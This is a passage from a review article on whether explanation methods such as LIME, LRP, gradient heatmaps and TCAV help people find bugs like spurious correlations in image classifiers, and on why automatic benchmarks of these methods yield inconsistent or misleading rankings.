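They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same photographs. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

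These results support a capability claim, since the students did much better with explanations than without. However, no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the extra 13 students might have noticed the snow anyway. The experiment also didn't compare LIME with another explanation method or with a direct baseline, such as painting out the snow and running the classifier again, so it gives no reason to think LIME is the best method for the job.

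Another experiment in the LIME paper did compare LIME with another explanation method. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the raw posts, including giveaways such as author names, and scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on religious and atheist websites. The other was trained on cleaned posts and scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The usual test of held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the worse classifier. Online workers, 100 in each condition, were good at choosing the better one from explanations of a few posts. They did better with LIME than with a greedy method that removes the most influential words one at a time. This is evidence that LIME is better than one simple alternative for lay users working with text. Ribeiro and colleagues knew which classifier was better because they had tested both on the websites, and anyone with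 suitable outside data can use the same direct test as a baseline.

In a well-known later demonstration, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to show that an image classifier recognised many horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. LRP passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels, and the resulting heatmaps highlighted the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier called the car a horse. Their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, is named after a horse that appeared to understand human language but was reading his questioners' facial expressions, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

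Nobody had planted this bug, so the case is more realistic than the husky one. The heatmaps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect the bug, and a direct test confirmed it. But they did not measure how often engineers would have found the tag without heatmaps or with another method, so this case too is only evidence that heatmaps can help find such a bug.

### Four planted bugs

A method that finds one bug may miss others. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four bugs and tried 15 feature-attribution methods on them. Two bugs were in the training data, one was in the model's weights, and one was in the inputs the model received after training.

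**Spurious correlation.** The researchers pasted every bird in a set of training photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. They compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal map that gives all the weight to the background. They measured the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and was close to zero for random heatmaps.

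Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, are variants of SmoothGrad, and both scored below 0.08. The researchers also used a second ideal map, which they adjusted using the method's own heatmap for the background without an animal. This map is lenient because each method's own output partly determines what it is scored against. Every method scored at least 0.78 against it, and VarGrad rose from second-to-last to first, with 0.98. Most of the methods pass with either map.

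**Mislabelled training examples.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared two heatmaps for the same training image, one from a network that had learned the correct label and one from a network that had learned the wrong label. The heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so a person would have little chance of spotting the wrong label from the heatmap. This is probably because a heatmap shows only where the important pixels are, and a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same part of the picture.

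Adebayo and colleagues also briefly tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. They ranked each training example by its influence on the model's prediction for that same example. A tester checking in that order would have had to go through about 11% of the training set, on average, to reach a mislabelled example, compared with about half in random order. The researchers call this promising but say it needs much more testing. They did not compare it with the simpler approach of starting with the examples that the model fits worst.

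**Re-initialised weights.** A coding error can replace trained weights with random ones. The researchers simulated this by randomising the layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from the top layer down. A useful heatmap should change as more layers become random. Heatmaps from Guided Backprop, Deconvnet, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and some versions of LRP hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised.

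**Out-of-distribution inputs.** Finally, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the heatmaps with those from a network trained on clothing. Some looked alike. For example, the digit network's gradient heatmaps had a similarity of 0.70 to the clothing network's, even though their pixel rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. A program that compared the rankings would have detected the difference, but a person who looked at the pictures might well have missed it.

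### Why some heatmaps ignore the upper layers

The methods that failed the weights test all modify back-propagation, the procedure that carries a signal from the output down through the layers to the pixels. In an ordinary gradient, positive and negative contributions can cancel, so the result depends on what each layer does. Guided Backprop discards negative signals at many points, and the other methods that failed also favour positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that the heatmaps of such methods converge towards a single pattern as the signal passes through more layers.

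A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each layer receives two non-negative numbers, a and b, and passes down 2a + b and a + 2b. If the top layer sends (1, 0), the next four layers produce (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and (41, 40). If it sends (0, 1) instead, the result after four layers is (40, 41), which is almost the same even though the starting signals had nothing in common. A heatmap shows only the relative sizes of the numbers, so it keeps almost none of the information from the top layer.

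The failure may not matter much in practice for this bug. Random weights ruin a model's accuracy, and a developer can detect this by running the model on a few labelled examples. The failure matters more for other bugs, because a heatmap that barely depends on the upper layers cannot reveal a fault in what those layers have learned.

### What the testers looked at

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% of the participants reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions of the breeds, and heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and explained why. The study included a healthy model and four faulty cases: a model trained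 on spurious backgrounds, one trained on random labels, one with a random top layer, and a healthy model applied to unfamiliar breeds.

The testers firmly rejected the model with random labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected the model with the random top layer and the one applied to unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases they relied mainly on the wrong predictions and seldom on the heatmaps. The label bug was also much easier to see than in the automatic test, because all the labels were random, compared with only 10% in that test.

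The model with spurious backgrounds was harder to judge. Its testers saw dogs on the backgrounds it had learned, where its predictions would mostly have been right. With gradient heatmaps, testers gave the healthy model an average rating of 3.88 and this one 2.35. With SmoothGrad, the ratings were 3.77 and 1.98. With Integrated Gradients, testers slightly preferred the faulty model, rating it 3.05 and the healthy one 2.81. Yet in the automatic test, Integrated Gradients had the highest score of all 15 methods against the first ideal map. The two tests used different networks and photographs, so the contrast may be partly a coincidence, but it is still a reason not to choose a debugging tool by its automatic score.

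The study had no group that saw only predictions, so it cannot establish how much the heatmaps helped. The researchers also point out that most people can recognise a wrong prediction about dogs. A tester who can't read X-rays would not be able to spot wrong predictions about them.

### Signals the tester does not suspect

In each of these planted tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for, but an engineer who receives a model from somebody else usually doesn't. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested the two situations separately. It used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image from the pre-puberty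 class.

They confirmed each bug by adding the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. If the model then moved more than 85% of these images to the linked class, they counted it as faulty. To count as healthy, a model had to move less than 10%, for every signal and class.

Four attribution methods could detect the tag when it was in the image. On the hand X-rays, Guided Backprop matched the ideal map best, at 0.81, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67. For the blur, however, no method scored above 0.35 on any dataset.

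False alarms were common. The researchers put the tag on images and explained the predictions of healthy models, which ignore it. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps for healthy models had a similarity score of 0.76 with the "all tag" map, slightly higher than the 0.71 for faulty models. A gradient heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

The researchers imitated a tester who knows nothing about the tag by comparing heatmaps from faulty and healthy models on images without the tag. High similarity means that the faulty model looks healthy. On the hand X-rays, Guided Backprop scored 0.75 and the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39. The researchers' rule of thumb is that anything below 0.4 is weak similarity, so those three methods did respond to the fault in some way. But a tester rarely has a healthy copy of the same model for comparison,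 and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

On all three datasets, Guided Backprop had the best score for the known tag and the worst score for the unknown tag. Debugging therefore includes at least two tasks, confirming a suspected fault and discovering an unsuspected one, and the best method for one may be the worst for the other.

The same study also tested TCAV and methods that rank training images by influence. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, which the user defines with a set of example images. When the researchers supplied the signals as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not reveal that the models were faulty. Influence ranking detected all three signals if the tester started with an image that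 contained the signal. Both methods therefore require someone to suspect the signal before they can detect it.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. One group received a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. Unlike the earlier study, this one had a control condition in which people saw only the predictions. The median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

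| What people saw | No warning, healthy model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, healthy model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because no group's median rating fell below the midpoint of 3. With a warning, only the people who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Requiring a median below 3 is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to deploy a model, but it is stricter than necessary for showing that a method can help people detect a fault. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median from 4 to 3 and left the healthy model's at 4. Influence rankings lowered both medians, so they made people more sceptical without helping them tell the models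 apart. A one-point drop might be enough to prompt a second look at a model, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show much more.

Nearly all the students in the husky experiment spotted the snow without being warned about it, which seems to conflict with these results. But the snow was easy to see, and two of the ten predictions were mistakes that hinted at it. The students also had to guess what the classifier was using, while the later testers had to decide whether to recommend a model. Explanations may help more with the first task than the second.

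*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added coughs to recordings of emotional speech so that a model would learn to rely on them. An explanation method that scores each moment of a recording located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, which means that a moment inside a cough scored higher than a moment elsewhere about 92% of the time. The test doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who didn't know about it, because the researchers already knew where the coughs were and no developer took part. The explanation for a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a developer might have trouble telling the two models apart.

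### Does a more faithful method find more bugs?

Testing every method with people is expensive, so an automatic faithfulness score that predicted success at debugging would be valuable. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to provide one in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They began with a problem in the common practice of testing an explanation by deleting its top-ranked features. In one example, a model judged whether a piece of code had a security flaw. Deleting the 20% of words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest cut the model's score by 72.39%, but deleting a random 20% cut it by 88.13%. They attribute such results to the deletions, which produce inputs unlike any in the training data.

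Their three replacements, called trend tests, avoid damaging the input:

- The first test plants a backdoor, such as a small white square that makes the network choose a particular label, and saves copies of the network while it learns the trick. As the network responds more strongly to the square, the explanation should give the square more weight.
- The second test uses a fully trained network and reveals more and more of the square, from 10% to 100%.
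- The third test needs no backdoor. It checks whether explanations stop changing during training at the same time as the network's error does.

In each test, the score is the correlation between the two trends. A method's score can still differ widely between tests. In the researchers' illustrations, the plain gradient scored 0.979 on the first test and −0.880 on the second. They therefore average the three scores. Integrated Gradients and a smoothed variant of it, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared, did well on most of their image datasets.

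He and colleagues tested whether the scores predict success at debugging by training a network on aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared was more faithful than Integrated Gradients on the trend tests for this network. It also registered the planted correlation better, since its heatmaps had a similarity of 0.81 to a map of the background, compared with 0.25 for Integrated Gradients.

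This is only one comparison between two methods on one network, and a faithfulness score no better than chance would still have ranked the right method first half the time. The researchers had tested ten methods earlier in the paper but reported background scores for only these two. The experiment had no human participants.

Scoring against the background map may also have been unfair to Integrated Gradients, whose heatmap highlighted both the sky and the aeroplane. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network classified images by the background in 64.55% of cases and by the object in the rest. It was apparently using both, so a heatmap that marks both may be more accurate. The 2020 tests by Adebayo and colleagues had nearly the same design but gave a very different impression of Integrated Gradients, which came first with a score of 0.70 against a similar background map.

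### Neckties and smiles

A recent case involves DetoxAI, an open-source toolkit for reducing bias in image classifiers. In CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, neckties are strongly associated with men. Stefanowski reports that models trained on CelebA consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling, and describes how the DetoxAI team used heatmaps to detect the bias.

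In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) selected training photographs to strengthen the link between neckties and smiling, then trained a network to recognise smiles. They calculated how much of the heatmap's total weight fell inside a rectangle drawn around the area where a necktie would be. In LRP heatmaps averaged over 128 images, this area was prominent, especially for people who wore a tie and were not smiling. When people in ties were smiling, the area counted against the correct answer.

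The heatmaps also showed the effects of repairs. Two repair methods that remove a concept from the network's internal representation shifted most of the heatmap weight from the tie to the face. A third, which changed only the score threshold for answering "smiling", left the heatmaps unchanged. After that repair, a developer who looked only at error rates might think the bias was fixed, but the heatmap would show that the network was still using the tie.

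This is good evidence that heatmaps can track a bias whose location is known, but not that they can discover one, because Sztukiewicz and colleagues chose the necktie and drew the rectangle in advance. In the example that introduces the toolkit in *DetoxAI* (Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, 2025), the engineers learn of the problem from the system's mistakes on people in neckties before they turn to the toolkit. Comparing error rates for people with and without ties would reveal such a bias without any heatmap, as long as someone had labelled the ties. The experiments led to the same conclusions with LRP and Integrated Gradients, but they did not test whether either method was better at helping an engineer.

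### Bug detection without explanations

When a signal is already suspected, it is hard to do better than testing for it directly. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and counted how many predictions switched. This count separated every faulty model from every healthy one because they had used it to define the two groups, so an explanation method could at best have tied with it. But the direct test requires a way to add or remove the signal, which is easy for a tag but difficult for, say, the patient's age in an X-ray.

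Direct tests can also find some signals that nobody suspects. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a network that detected objects in everyday photographs. It found 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. When the researchers covered the people in pictures that contained both, the prediction changed 63% of the time. Their system, SPIRE, runs this test for every pair of objects and sorts the results, so a developer doesn't have to suspect a link between rackets and people beforehand. But someone must first outline the objects in the photographs, and SPIRE cannot find signals other than those objects, such as a blur. The grey box used to cover a person may also affect the prediction by itself.

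Plumb and colleagues show one photograph in which a gradient heatmap would have misled a developer. The heatmap suggests that the network ignores the person, but the network misses the racket when the person is removed and still reports a racket when only the person remains. This example shows that heatmaps can fail, but not how often they do. The researchers did not run a trial comparing engineers who used heatmaps with engineers who used SPIRE.

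For text, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a screening test that needs only labels and predictions. It takes a list of candidate cues, each associated with a label, and finds the examples that contain the cue but have a different label. If the model predicts the associated label significantly more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to further tests. For example, suppose a film reviewer's name usually appears in positive reviews. A model that relied on the name would classify too many of that reviewer's negative reviews as positive. Like SPIRE, the screen can quantify a suspicion, but the candidate cues have to come from another source.

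Trials comparing explanations with direct tests still appear to be rare. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods. Demonstrations since 2016 give fairly strong evidence that explanation methods can find spurious signals that are visible and already suspected, but they do little to show which method a developer should use.

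The table summarises the results by bug and type of method. "Shown" means the method registered the bug in at least one experiment, which may not have involved users. "Not compared" means these experiments give no usable result.

| Bug | Gradients, LIME and SHAP | Modified back-propagation | Concept tests (TCAV) | Influence rankings | Direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible spurious signal, suspected | Shown, with false alarms | Shown, with false alarms | Shown | Shown | Shown |
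| Background blur, suspected | Failed | Failed | Failed | Shown | Shown |
| Spurious signal, unsuspected | Mixed: snow found, hospital tag mostly missed | Mixed: horse tag found, hospital tag missed | Mostly failed | Failed | Shown only for listed objects or cues |
| Mislabelled training examples | Failed | Failed | Not compared | Promising in a small trial | Not compared |
| Re-initialised weights | Shown | Failed for upper layers | Not compared | Not compared | Shown by the drop in accuracy |
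| Out-of-distribution inputs | Unreliable by eye | Unreliable by eye | Not compared | Not compared | Shown when people could recognise wrong predictions |

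## How do benchmarks produce misleading rankings?

Few experiments have compared explanation methods on real debugging, so most rankings come from benchmarks that score heatmaps automatically. A benchmark can cover many more methods than an experiment with people, and it may be the only comparison available to a developer choosing a method. But a ranking can change with the metric, the type of data or the type of network, and the top-ranked method may be no better than a random heatmap.

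### From 378,000 scores to one ranking

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, one of the largest benchmarks. It covers 17 heatmap methods, 20 metrics and three types of data: images, volumes (three-dimensional medical scans) and point clouds (sets of points in space that describe an object's shape). For each type of data, it uses three datasets and three networks: two convolutional networks and a transformer, which uses attention weights to combine information from all parts of an input.

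Three of the 17 methods read those attention weights, so they work only on transformers. The image tests therefore use 14 methods on each of the two convolutional networks and all 17 on the transformer, for 45 pairs of method and network. With three datasets and 20 metrics, these pairs give 2,700 combinations. Volumes add another 2,700. Point clouds add 2,160, because the researchers left Grad-CAM and two related methods out of those tests. The total is 7,560.

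Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness. Six measure robustness, which is high if the heatmap stays much the same when the input changes slightly. Three measure complexity, and these favour heatmaps that concentrate on few pixels. LATEC turns heatmaps into ranks in five steps:

1. Compute heatmaps for up to 1,000 inputs from each dataset, with every method and network. Keep only the positive scores, because some methods have no negative ones.
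2. Score the heatmaps of 50 inputs per dataset with every metric. This gives 378,000 scores.
3. Put the scores on a common scale, and take the median of each set of 50.
4. For each type of data and each metric, average a method's medians across datasets and networks, then rank the methods.
5. Average a method's ranks over all the metrics for the same property, such as faithfulness.

Klein and colleagues use ranks because the raw scores are on different scales. A correlation can't exceed 1, for example, while some error measures have no upper limit. But ranks don't show how far apart the methods are, so the methods in first and second place may have almost equal scores.

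### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

Two of the faithfulness metrics, Pixel Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation, black out pixels and record how far the network's output falls. Pixel Flipping uses only the order in which the heatmap ranks the pixels. It blacks out the 224 highest-scoring pixels first, then the next 224, and so on. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of outputs is better.

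Faithfulness Correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores. It blacks out 224 random pixels and records the fall in the output and the sum of the heatmap's scores for those pixels. It repeats this with 100 random sets of pixels and calculates the correlation between the fall and the sum.

The two metrics can rank heatmaps of the same image differently. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.80 for "horse". Blacking out the head lowers the score by 0.40, the body by 0.38, the fence by 0.02 and the sky by 0, and these effects are additive. One heatmap scores the four regions 100, 3, 2 and 1. Another scores them 38, 40, 2 and 0.

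The first heatmap ranks higher on Pixel Flipping because it has the regions in the right order. Its first deletion lowers the output to 0.40, while the second heatmap's lowers it to 0.42, and after that there is no difference. But the first heatmap greatly understates the importance of the body. When we black out one region at a time, the falls in output correlate at 0.62 with the first heatmap's scores and at over 0.99 with the second's. An engineer who only wants to know where to look first could use either.

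In LATEC's image tests, Occlusion, which hides one region at a time, ranked second of 17 methods on Faithfulness Correlation and 16th on Pixel Flipping. Its ranks on the 11 faithfulness metrics have a standard deviation of 5.1, about the same as the 4.9 expected from random ranks between 1 and 17. Klein and colleagues attribute this variation partly to some metrics resembling the methods they rank. Occlusion did well on a metric that also hides whole regions and badly on metrics that remove pixels in finer steps.

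The researchers tested how often the metrics for a property agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. On images, the metrics passed this test in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, Gradient × Input, Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. With so few metrics, the test could easily miss real agreement, so the other 73% of cases don't all show a conflict.

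Metrics can agree that a method is poor, or agree and all be wrong in the same way. They mostly agreed that KernelSHAP was poor, with a mean faithfulness rank on images of 14.3 out of 17. The three complexity metrics agreed about nearly every method, but they rated Grad-CAM's broad patches as more complex than scattered single pixels. Klein and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and attribute it to the metrics, which treat each pixel separately without accounting for whether the important pixels are close together.

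### Reversals between types of data

LIME had the worst mean faithfulness rank of any method on images, about 14.7 of 17, and the best on point clouds, 5.2 of 14. Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs, had a mean rank of about 5.7 on images and 8.0 on point clouds. A developer who used the image results to choose between the two would therefore pick the one that ranked worse on point clouds.

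The rankings reverse even more sharply for convolutional networks alone. Expected Gradients ranked first for faithfulness on images and last of 11 on point clouds. Grad-CAM ranked third of 14 on images and last on volumes, where its heatmaps were coarser and less focused.

Klein and colleagues call Expected Gradients consistently one of the top methods for faithfulness and robustness, and recommend it as a first choice in various situations. Their image and volume results support this, but their point-cloud results do not. On point clouds, its mean rank was 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness. The average of the ranks from 1 to 14 is 7.5, so it was no better than a typical method there.

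LIME may have done poorly on images partly because of how the researchers ran it. They divided each image into a grid of 196 patches, but their published settings allow LIME only ten altered copies of the image, far too few to estimate 196 separate weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because LIME also had only ten copies for the 1,024 points of a point cloud and still came first. But a developer who runs LIME with thousands of copies would be using a rather different method from the one that came last on images.

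### Reversals between types of network

The type of network made the most difference to class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, and to LRP. The table shows some of their faithfulness ranks, with Expected Gradients for comparison.

| Method and data | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, images | 3 of 14 | 9.5 of 17 |
| Grad-CAM++, images | 4 of 14 | 14 of 17 |
| LRP, point clouds | 5 of 11 | 13.5 of 14 |
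| Expected Gradients, images | 1 of 14 | 1 of 17 |

The transformer rankings include the three attention methods, which could push any other method down by up to three places. The methods in the first three rows fell by 6.5 places or more, so adding the attention methods can't account for the whole drop.

A transformer has no final convolutional layer to build a class activation map from, so Klein and colleagues had to rearrange the output of its last block into a picture. They suggest that this block and a convolutional layer may not represent the same things.

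The rules LRP used to divide up the output of the convolutional networks do not work properly on transformers, so Klein and colleagues switched to another rule. The two LRP results are therefore for different versions of the method. For transformers, Klein and colleagues recommend a method that combines LRP with attention weights. It ranked second for faithfulness on images, where LRP's rank was 16.5, but the two tied for last on point clouds.

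### How far does a ranking carry over?

Apart from these exceptions, LATEC's rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks within one type of data. The methods' average ranks differed little between the image datasets of everyday photographs, retinal scans and satellite pictures. The faithfulness rankings for different networks were also positively correlated, though less strongly for point clouds. A hospital that can't run its own benchmark could therefore get some guidance from results on similar scans.

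Elangovan and Ting (2026) are more pessimistic. Their position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, gathers evidence that rankings of explanation methods are unstable and cites LATEC as confirmation. LATEC did find conflicts between metrics, and its results differ greatly between types of data. But it also found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks, which the position paper's summary of LATEC omits.

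The position paper gets stronger support from another of its sources, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024). That study compared eight methods on 13 pairings of six convolutional networks with four image datasets. For each pairing, the researchers removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, which made 26 test cases.

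Elangovan and Ting report that the rankings diverged widely between datasets, networks and removal orders. But Duan and colleagues also found that the rankings were very consistent between copies of the same network saved at different points in its training. A developer who benchmarks methods on one version of a model may therefore not need to repeat the benchmark after every round of training.

The two benchmarks probably disagree partly because they measure stability differently. LATEC averages each method's ranks over many metrics, while Duan and colleagues rank the methods separately in each test case. If two methods are almost equally good, a small change can swap their places, which alters the ranking in one test case but hardly affects an average over 11 metrics.

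The variety of the datasets matters too. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) tested methods on eight image datasets, from 28×28-pixel handwritten digits to 224×224-pixel photographs, and found that results on one dataset do not necessarily apply to another. Results differed less among the three datasets of large photographs, which is consistent with LATEC. Together, the three benchmarks suggest that a ranking is a reasonable first guess for similar data and networks, but a poor guide when either changes a lot.

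Elangovan and Ting also ran their own experiment, but it ranks networks rather than explanation methods. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and compared heatmaps from before and after the final phase of training. Their main measure was the area the two heatmaps shared, divided by the total area that either covered. They included only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

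| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears to have the most stable explanations when the method is LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, but DenseNet201 does when it is Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks changed places, and ResNet50V2 came last both times, so the result is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting call it. It does support their main claim, that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method.

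Stability is less clearly desirable here. The final phase of training changed the networks' weights and made the networks more accurate. A faithful heatmap should change if the network starts using different evidence, so a low overlap may correctly reflect what happened. A heatmap that never changed would be useless to an engineer checking whether retraining had removed a fault.

### Winners that may not work

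A ranking always puts some method first, even if none of the methods works. LATEC ranks methods against one another, and Klein and colleagues state that it does not evaluate how faithful any individual method is. Testing that requires a null baseline. Two other benchmarks included one, and their results were discouraging.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made images in which they knew which pixels carried information about the class. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels and showed one or two four-block Tetris shapes on a noisy background. In one task, the network had to tell a T from an L at any position and rotation. In another, every image contained both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depended on whether one was lighter and the other darker. Combining four tasks with three kinds of background gave 12 datasets of 40,000 images each.

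The researchers trained up to three kinds of model per dataset, choosing the strength of the shapes so that average accuracy was at least 80%. They compared 16 explanation methods with four maps that don't depend on the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge detectors (Sobel and Laplace filters). One of their scores was the share of a heatmap's weight that fell on the shapes. In the matching task, the shapes cover at least an eighth of the image, so random numbers would put about that share of their weight on them.

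Popular methods often did not do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors. On backgrounds of smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method in both tasks described above. Performance varied so much between tasks and models that Clark and colleagues declined to name a best method.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. A model can make good use of a pixel that has no such association. Suppose one pixel contains signal plus noise, x₁ = s + n, and a background pixel contains only the same noise, x₂ = n. The second pixel by itself is useless for predicting the class, but a model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. A heatmap that highlights x₂ correctly shows that the model uses it, but Clark and colleagues would count it as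 a false positive.

Smoothing the noise creates this kind of relationship between neighbouring pixels, and the Laplace filter won most clearly on smoothed backgrounds. Most explanation methods did better on unsmoothed noise. The researchers also caution that the shapes in the rotation task stand out more than objects do in real photographs, which presumably helps an edge detector.

Even so, the comparison reveals a problem that ranking only the 16 methods would have hidden. An edge detector produces the same map whatever the model has learned, so it can't distinguish a healthy model from a faulty one. If it outscores LIME and SHAP, either those methods are failing at the task or the score measures something other than information about the model. Either way, a high rank is poor evidence that a method can find bugs.

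In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) used null baselines to test the metrics themselves. They applied 14 metrics to nine real methods and three baselines: a random map, a Sobel edge detector and a blob always in the centre of the image. They explained the predictions of two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and of a third network on 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images.

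A good faithfulness metric should rank all three dummies near the bottom, but none of the six tested did so for every network and dataset. Pixel Flipping gave the random map a good rank on one type of network. Another metric ranked the central blob first or last, depending on the dataset. The random map probably did well because the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data, which is the reason He and colleagues gave when random deletions beat Integrated Gradients.

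Dummy methods can also score high when a metric is working correctly. The central blob ranked first on two of the robustness metrics, and that ranking was correct because the blob never changes. Robustness is therefore worth little unless a method is also faithful.

The colour that replaces a deleted pixel can matter as much as the choice of metric. Stassin and colleagues repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random replacement, and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the Selectivity metric, τ stayed above 0.85 whatever the replacement, but for Pixel Flipping it was sometimes below 0.2. Two rankings with a τ of 0.2 order only 60% of pairs the same way, compared with about half for unrelated rankings.

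Some methods beat a null baseline. Gevaert and colleagues compared each method with a random map on 256 correctly classified images per dataset. On handwritten digits, most methods were significantly better than random on nearly all the metrics. On clothing images of the same size, Grad-CAM, its relatives, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad did much worse than the other methods. These results support the claim that many methods can do the task on digits, but the metrics are only proxies. The researchers suggest an edge detector as a more demanding baseline.

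### When the expert's outline is the wrong answer

Some benchmarks avoid deleting pixels by comparing heatmaps with an expert's outline. This invites the "true explanation" fallacy that Biecek and Samek describe, which can distort a ranking. Duan and colleagues raise a similar objection.

In the earlier example, a hospital group has 20 image classifiers, ten of them faulty. Suppose the working classifiers use the tumour and the faulty ones use a tag printed in the corner of the image. A faithful explanation method highlights whatever the classifier uses, so its heatmaps overlap the radiologist's outline of the tumour by 0.8 for the working classifiers and 0 for the faulty ones, which averages 0.4. A second method highlights anything that looks like a tumour, whichever classifier it is explaining, so its overlap is 0.7 for all 20.

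The benchmark would rank the second method first, by 0.7 to 0.4. Yet an engineer could use the faithful method to correctly sort all 20 classifiers into healthy and faulty, and could not do so with the second method, because its heatmaps would look the same for both groups. Including more faulty models in the benchmark would lower the faithful method's average further.

Gevaert and colleagues call the underlying distinction model-centric versus data-centric attribution. Model-centric attribution concerns which features a particular model uses, while data-centric attribution concerns which features are informative in the data. The two can differ even when nothing is wrong with the model, because it may need only some of the informative features. Clark and colleagues recognise this problem, and one of their scores does not penalise a heatmap for leaving out part of a shape. However, they still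 penalise it for highlighting a background pixel that the model uses.

The same ambiguity affects a benchmark result that Elangovan and Ting cite, in which seven heatmap methods were significantly worse than radiologists at locating findings on chest X-rays. The heatmaps may have misrepresented the networks, or the networks may have relied on other parts of the X-rays, and the comparison with radiologists can't show which. It is still the right comparison for a hospital that wants heatmaps to show doctors where a tumour is. To test heatmaps for debugging, researchers need models whose faults they already know, as in the unit tests that some have proposed.

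### A pooled winner that is best nowhere

When rankings differ between settings, combining them can put a method first that nobody should use. Duan and colleagues combine the rankings from their 26 test cases to reduce the bias of any one setting. For every pair of methods, they calculate the share of cases in which one ranks above the other, then convert these shares into a single leaderboard.

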